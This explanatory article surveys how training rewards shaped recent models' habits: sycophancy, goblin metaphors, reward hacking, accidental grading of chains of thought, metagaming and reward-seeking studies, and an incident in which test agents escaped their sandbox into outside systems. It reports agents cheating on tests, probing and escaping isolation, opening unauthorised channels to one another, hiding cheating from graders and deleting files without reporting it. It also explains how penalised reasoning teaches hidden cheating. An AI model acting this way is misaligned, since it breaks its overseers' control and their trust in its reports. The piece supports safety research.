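OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the sycophancy score on a fixed set of test conversations fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model and 0.040 for its reasoning model. In early tests on real traffic, sycophantic responses were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. The improvement is large, but OpenAI did not explain how far the grader used in these tests differed from the one that supplied the reward. If they were similar, some of the gain could come from learning what that grader scores well.

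Users found GPT-5 too formal, so OpenAI soon made it "warmer and friendlier" with touches such as "Good question", according to an announcement quoted in the forum post *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*. OpenAI found no rise in sycophancy in internal tests. The user who posted the announcement complained that "Great question!" had started appearing in responses.

### Flattery in recent models

Whether praise is excessive depends on who receives it and for what. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, give the example of a sum such as 5 + 5, which may deserve praise from a child but not from a mathematics professor. They therefore estimated how much praise each user's contribution deserved and counted the responses that exceeded it:

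| Model | All responses | Moral reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0% | 41.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 53.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 32.3% | 67.7% |

Excessive praise was much rarer on questions with definite answers, with Claude's rate at 0.3% in chemistry, for example. Deciding which praise is excessive is partly a matter of taste, and two experienced schoolteachers agreed only moderately with the researchers' judgments.

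*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) mainly measured which side of a decision a model argued for, but it also rated how much the model agreed with and flattered the user. The researchers sent 102 models, including versions of GPT-5.6, messages from people leaning one way or the other on decisions such as how to invest or whether to share money. On average, every model gave more arguments for the person's leaning than against it, and every model also agreed with and flattered the person. There was no significant trend since 2024 in the share of supporting arguments, agreement or flattery. This is consistent with OpenAI's figures for GPT-5, because one company's new model can improve on its last without there being an overall trend across models from 17 companies.

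In an experiment with 1,500 people, participants found a chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary version. In the A/B test of April 2025, by contrast, users liked the more flattering model. The experiment concerned economic decisions, and people may welcome more flattery when they talk about their own lives, which could explain the difference.

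Human preferences do reward some flattery, but the effect depends on whom researchers ask and about what. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three public collections of comparisons. In Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote for one of two answers, the preferred answer agreed more with the user in 28.4% of cases and less in 19.8%, a gap of 8.6 points. The gap grew to 23.4 points when the user had made an invalid moral claim. For such claims in a collection designed to capture diverse values from five countries, the less agreeable answer was preferred more often, by 2.3 points. Chatbot Arena's votes are probably the closest of the three to ChatGPT's thumbs, which makes OpenAI's explanation more plausible.

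Models can also learn flattery from AI graders. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with GRPO against graders whose instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness. After 1,000 steps, its rate of inappropriate agreement was about 3 points higher than under matching instructions that played those values down. The researchers chose values that they expected to cause trouble, so the result shows that the effect is possible but doesn't establish how common it is. They also found that giving a model a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average across 14 models. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

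OpenAI has since published less about sycophancy for at least some releases. *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's system card for the versions that entered ChatGPT in August, has no separate sycophancy test, but it does report on emotional reliance, a related problem. In deliberately difficult simulated conversations, 96.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's messages complied with the emotional reliance policy, compared with 98.9% for the model it replaced. OpenAI did not see more undesirable responses of this kind in its online trials.

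### Goblins

The second habit, using goblin metaphors, was much less serious. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking the model's verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked to include them in the check. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not look alarming at the time, so the habit remained.

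The goblin metaphors became more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found a pattern. ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, and one of them, "Nerdy", had a system prompt describing an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". On average, the word therefore appeared about 78 times as often in a Nerdy response as in other responses.

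The prompt alone could have explained some of this, since a playful style invites odd metaphors. To check whether training also contributed, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare rollouts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with rollouts from the same task that did not. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited. OpenAI had meant to reward playfulness and had unknowingly rewarded creature metaphors too.

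### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but as training went on, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training.

All personalities use the same network, so an update for one can affect the others. Bogdanovici wrote in a blog post that completely isolating a personality in such a model is "a product fantasy". In a toy model of this effect, the log-odds of mentioning a goblin are s without the Nerdy prompt and s + n with it, and each update on a Nerdy response raises s and n equally. If training raises the rate with the prompt from 1% to 4%, the rate without it rises from, say, 0.1% to 0.2%, even though no response without the prompt was rewarded. In the real model, the two rates grew almost in proportion, which suggests that most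 of what it learned was in the shared part, corresponding to s.

Transfer within one training run was only part of the problem, because OpenAI also reuses its models' outputs as training data. It described a loop with five steps:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded examples contain a distinctive word.
3. The word appears more often in rollouts.
4. OpenAI uses some of these rollouts for supervised fine-tuning.
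5. The model becomes more likely to use the word.

Suppose 1% of rollouts mention a goblin, and OpenAI keeps 40% of these for fine-tuning but only 25% of the others. Goblins then appear in 1.6% of the fine-tuning examples. If each new model learns the rate in its examples and the selection repeats, the share reaches 2.5% after two rounds and 6.2% after four. Removing the faulty reward after the second round would stop the growth, but goblins would still appear in 2.5% of the examples.

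GPT-5.5 inherited the habit in much this way. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered training data containing creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and its supervised fine-tuning data contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also appeared suspiciously in the data, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting in ChatGPT, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had without the Nerdy setting.

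OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked GPT-5.5 for a unicorn drawn in text characters and got something more like a goblin, as The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reported. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex never to mention goblins or similar creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant". It also published a command that let users remove the instruction.

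### Two investigations and their fixes

OpenAI noticed the flattery within days of releasing the update but took months to trace the source of the goblin metaphors. It could quickly undo the GPT-4o update because the previous version was still available. The goblin metaphors were already in the data for a later model, so going back one version would not have removed them from GPT-5.5.

The evidence about the cause is still better for the goblin metaphors than for the flattery. A program can count a word and compare how a reward scores outputs with and without it, whereas judging flattery requires deciding how much praise a person deserves. OpenAI published figures linking the Nerdy reward to creature words, but none for the effect of the thumbs reward on flattery. It did not report the most direct test in either case, which would have been to retrain a model without the suspected reward.

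Some critics considered the goblin fix superficial and thought the deeper problem was that OpenAI did not understand its reinforcement learning well enough. The Codex instruction and the word filter are superficial in that they target the symptom, but removing the reward dealt with a cause. Bogdanovici asked more specifically whether compliments and a mentor-like tone had increased along with the goblin metaphors. If they had, filtering out creature words would leave the rest of the style in place. OpenAI did not publish measurements of these other traits.

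OpenAI reported that the investigation had produced new tools for auditing models' behaviour and fixing problems "at their root", but did not describe them in detail. Researchers could use the comparison of rollouts to study other habits, including the cheating that reinforcement learning can teach coding agents. However, they would first need to know which habit to look for. Codex could identify the reward that favoured goblins only because a researcher and many users had already noticed the word.

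## 2025–2026: Cheating for reward and the grading of written reasoning

Cheating was easier to trace than the goblin metaphors because OpenAI's reasoning models often wrote down what they were about to do. OpenAI tried to keep this evidence reliable by not scoring the written reasoning, but discovered in 2026 that it had scored the reasoning by accident. That year, OpenAI also found that training had rewarded some of its models for cheating.

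### Why checkable tasks invite cheating

Flattery has no effect on a program that checks answers, but the program measures only a stand-in for what the designers want. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives the example of software tests, which stand in for working code. A model can pass them by writing a correct program, copying the expected outputs into the program, or tampering with the tests. Reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to repeat whichever method passed.

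IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes experiments in which nearly all the models spontaneously began to exploit flaws in their tasks. On some tasks, they found an exploit by chance, earned a reward for it and then used it more.

Hard tasks make the problem worse. Suppose a policy attempts a problem 16 times, exactly one attempt passes by cheating, and the program calculates advantages as in DeepSeek's GRPO:

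| Honest successes among the other 15 attempts | Advantage of the cheating attempt |
|---|---|
| 14 | +0.26 |
| 7 | +1.00 |
| 0 | +3.87 |

If the problem is impossible, honest attempts all score zero and the policy learns nothing until an attempt succeeds by cheating. That attempt gets the largest advantage possible in a group of 16 attempts. If the policy tries a cheat once in 1,000 attempts, the cheat would appear in about 160 of 10,000 such groups. Any method that compares a reward with the expected reward has a similar effect.

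Telling a model not to cheat may not help much. Rogero reproduces a 2025 test by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, in which a model cheated in 80% of attempts. The rate stayed at 80% when the prompt added "Please do not cheat" and rose to 95% when the prompt asked for methods the task's designer probably intended. Every rate in the test is a multiple of 5%, so METR may have used few attempts, and the rise could be due to chance.

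### Penalising the thought

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, gives examples of models writing out plans to cheat during training. In one that Rogero quotes, the model wrote that the tests only called its main program and checked what the program returned. It wrote "Let's hack" after planning to return success immediately whenever the input was empty.

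A second model can read such reasoning and alert the developers. But Baker and colleagues found that subtracting points whenever the reasoning mentions cheating can teach a model to hide its intentions while it continues to cheat.

An invented example shows why. Suppose honest work passes the tests 20% of the time, cheating always passes, and a monitor subtracts 1 if the reasoning contains a plan to cheat:

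| Behaviour | Average reward from tests | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Writes down a plan to cheat, then cheats | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Cheats without writing down the plan | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The penalty makes open cheating earn the least reward, but silent cheating still earns the most. Without the penalty, both earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour silent cheating and the monitor remains useful.

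OpenAI had said it put no such pressure on o1's reasoning. The experiment supported a broader rule that monitors may read the reasoning but graders should not score it.

According to Rogero, Anthropic found that learning to cheat for reward also drastically increased deception, disruption of monitors and sabotage of safety research. One of Anthropic's remedies was to tell the model during training that cheating was allowed, so that cheating did not mean disobeying. This worked better than training on human feedback, which removed the bad behaviour from casual chats but not from complex tasks. Researchers do not fully understand why the remedy works, and it has known gaps.

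### Graders that saw the reasoning

In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally broken its rule. During some of the reinforcement learning for recent models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant, the language models that graded rollouts could also read the chain of thought. OpenAI discovered this by checking past training runs with a system it had built to detect such grading.

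According to Redwood Research, which reviewed a draft of OpenAI's account, the affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's rollouts. Anthropic had made the same mistake in 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for three of its models.

OpenAI had two main reasons to think that the mistake had done little harm:

- Access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the scores the graders gave.
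- A measure of how well monitors can detect misbehaviour from the reasoning stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found this measure unaffected, but it did not rerun GPT-5.4 Thinking's.

OpenAI also ran experiments that deliberately rewarded certain properties of the reasoning, such as sounding more confident. These properties did not change substantially, although all but one of the experiments applied reward pressure to more samples than the accidental grading did in any released model.

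Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI. It estimated that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about releasing the affected models.

### What the evidence cannot exclude

Redwood's main reservation was that a small effect on the graders could go undetected and still matter in a very large training run. A grader that saw the reasoning and one that did not agreed about as often as two graders that did not see it but had slightly different instructions. If the second pair disagrees 3% of the time, which Redwood considered plausible, the comparison could miss an effect that changes 1% of scores.

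Redwood described a hypothetical case in which the model mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected rollouts, and the grader lowers the score only in those. Since 1.5% of all rollouts were affected, this would be 15 rollouts in a million. (Redwood's text gives a figure ten times as high, apparently by mistake.) If GPT-5.4 Thinking's training had about a billion rollouts, as Redwood guessed, about 15,000 of them would have taught the model not to mention such a wish. The rest of its reasoning would be unchanged, so OpenAI's monitoring measure would not detect the difference.

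OpenAI staff told Redwood that they thought this case unlikely but could not share their reasons. Redwood estimated about a 3% chance that the training had suppressed signs of misaligned goals or other concerning statements. If it had, a monitor would probably still catch the model planning a harmful action. The main loss would be evidence about the model's goals, and later models trained on its outputs could inherit the problem.

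Redwood also warned against focusing too much on accidental grading, because reasoning can become unreliable for other reasons. OpenAI sometimes trains new models to imitate the outputs of older ones, and rewards for final answers can change how a model reasons. Redwood considered it very plausible that both have a larger effect than accidental grading. OpenAI later found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, partly because the model became better at controlling its reasoning during reinforcement learning. OpenAI was "fairly confident" that direct grading was not a significant cause.

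### What the Hugging Face inquiry found in training

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a hacking test left their isolated environment and entered outside systems, including Hugging Face's, to look for answers. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. In August, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident, which covered what it had found in the research model's training.

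OpenAI used monitors to review the reasoning and actions in millions of rollouts and found that cheating had increased during the training runs that contributed to the incident. In most cases, agents found answers on public websites or in earlier versions of code, but some cheating was more elaborate. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library by testing inputs against a hidden original. The agent gained access to the original, copied it and earned a high reward. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes the reasoning in which the agent noted a possible "grading integrity issue" and then dismissed it with "We just need solve. Fine."

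In another task, the agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site and make the post's update time read a particular value. The site had no function for setting the time. The agent explored its environment, found that it had far more control over the computer than OpenAI intended, and used that control to change the time. It also received a positive reward. A check of the final result could not distinguish this from an acceptable solution, and the task may have had no acceptable solution.

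OpenAI found such probing especially common when tools or internet access were missing or faulty. It tries to repair broken tasks, but its training runs are so large that it can't ensure every problem is solvable as intended. In one training run in May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online files but had no internet access, a combination OpenAI had not meant to create. The agent tried to get around the restriction and failed. Less than three weeks later, other agents had got around it, helped by notes that agents left for one another.

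The hacking test showed a similar pattern. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 problems, but those 198 made up 93% of the problems that agents discussed in their notes. An unsolved problem was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

Training had also rewarded some of this unauthorised communication. OpenAI teaches its models to divide work among several agents through an official tool. In rare cases, agents without the tool made their own channels, and OpenAI attributed this to a habit carried over from that training. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

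Some models tried to hide their cheating from the automatic grader by altering their outputs or message records. None of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the records that its graders and monitors use, and OpenAI found little evidence that the models tried to deceive human reviewers. The models stated their intentions very openly in their reasoning, which made them much easier to catch than a model that cheats in the same way without writing about it.

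OpenAI wrote that the rewarded probing "may have contributed" to the research model's later behaviour. The timing supports this, but a rising rate during training does not prove it. The hacking test also ran without OpenAI's product safeguards. In preliminary experiments, adding the instructions and software that OpenAI uses for Codex cut the rate of such attacks by more than 99%.

### Alignment rewards and thresholds

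OpenAI plans to use alignment reward models throughout the reinforcement learning of its most capable models, so that the reward depends on how a model completes a task as well as on the result. It is also expanding its use of graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

Rewarding a model for reporting that a task is broken reduces how much cheating the graders need to catch. Suppose cheating earns a reward of 1 if it goes unnoticed and −1 if a grader catches it, while honest work on an impossible task earns 0. Cheating then earns more on average than honest work unless the grader catches at least half of the attempts. If reporting the broken task earns 0.5, reporting earns more than cheating once the grader catches more than a quarter. But if the reward for reporting is too high, the model could learn to report difficult tasks as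 broken.

OpenAI will also set thresholds for intervening in a training run. Staff will contain misbehaviour immediately, correct it during the run or correct it before the next one, depending on its severity. Monitors that read the reasoning should alert staff within 30 minutes of a serious problem. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company concluded that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems.

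The plan does not specify whether the alignment reward models will read the chain of thought. If they do, they could create the pressure that Baker and colleagues warned about. Monitors that only alert people could also create some pressure, though much less, if OpenAI keeps changing its training until the reasoning looks harmless.

### Models that reason about their graders

During the Hugging Face incident, most of the agents had already got the correct answer by cheating. They kept going, often for days, because they had read online that the test also checked how a model found its answer. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so continuing did not help them.

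OpenAI calls such reasoning about grading or oversight metagaming. Its March 2026 study, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, examines part of o3's reinforcement learning before any safety training. On alignment tests, the share of responses in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this training included no alignment tasks. That share stayed at zero on ability tests, but broader reasoning about grading increased on both kinds of test. Longer reasoning did not explain the change, because metagaming also increased in a test where the reasoning stayed about the same length.

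The model sometimes used unexpected words, such as "watchers" and "scoreboard", for whatever might be assessing it. A search for "grader" would therefore have missed some cases, and the researchers had to read many examples to discover these words.

They then compared the model at a late stage of this training with the released o3, which had also had safety training:

| Test | Metagaming before | Metagaming after | Misaligned actions before | Misaligned actions after |
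|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temptation to falsify logs | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Temptation to underperform deliberately | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

The researchers could not yet tell whether the apparent improvement in the first result came from better motives or from the model no longer writing down its reasoning about grading. On a third test, an impossible coding task, safety training reduced metagaming only from 62.1% to 58.3%.

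Metagaming is not misbehaviour in itself. Over the part of training the researchers studied, the rate of misaligned actions stayed similarly high or increased, depending on the test, and successful reward hacking in training remained very rare. In a sample of ChatGPT traffic, reviewers confirmed metagaming in about 0.03% of the model's turns.

### The grader against the developer

A model can also act on its beliefs about a grader without mentioning them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured behaviour directly. It defined reward-seeking as acting on what the model believes a grader rewards. This differs from reward hacking, because a model can skip difficult tests out of habit without considering the grader, and a reward-seeking model can behave well if it believes the grader rewards that.

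One of their experiments used two ways of writing the same Python code, a compact expression called a list comprehension and an ordinary loop:

1. The researchers wrote fictional articles and papers in which graders reward comprehensions, while OpenAI's leadership prefers loops.
2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences reversed.
3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and counted how often each used comprehensions.
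4. They subtracted the second copy's rate from the first's to get the "grader gap".

If the first copy uses comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is +50 points, which means the model follows the grader's preference over the leadership's. A gap of −50 points would mean it follows the leadership's. Using opposite documents for the two copies cancels out any general tendency to use comprehensions.

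The researchers applied this to several stages of o3's reinforcement learning, again without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during training, while gaps between other authorities, such as users and the leadership, stayed small. In tests of honesty, the later model's behaviour also depended much more on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task at any cost.

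They checked the method on a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood had trained to cheat. Its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model. This supports the measure, though the ordinary model's gap also shows that a model can favour the grader without being trained to cheat. The o3 results come from a single training run and do not establish how strongly the released model seeks reward.

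### Cheating rates in 2026

OpenAI's models cheated fairly often in outside tests in the summer of 2026. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same set-up, so it did not consider the results a robust measure of Sol's abilities. The UK AI Security Institute ran each model 475 times on hacking tasks and counted banned shortcuts, The Next Web reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The rates were 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, differences small enough to be due to chance. According to The Decoder, the institute concluded that cheating depends substantially on training techniques, including alignment training, as well as on raw ability.

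Rates for the newest OpenAI models are much lower on a different test. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives an example in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it. The table includes further figures from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026):

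| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Astra's low rate of 0.8% fits OpenAI's account of penalising cheating in training, but it cannot be compared directly with GPT-5.6 Sol's 12.6%, because the British institute used hacking tasks and Gray Swan used ordinary ones. Gray Swan keeps its tasks private so that they stay out of training data. OpenAI's models are therefore unlikely to have practised them, though awareness of being tested could still lower the rates.
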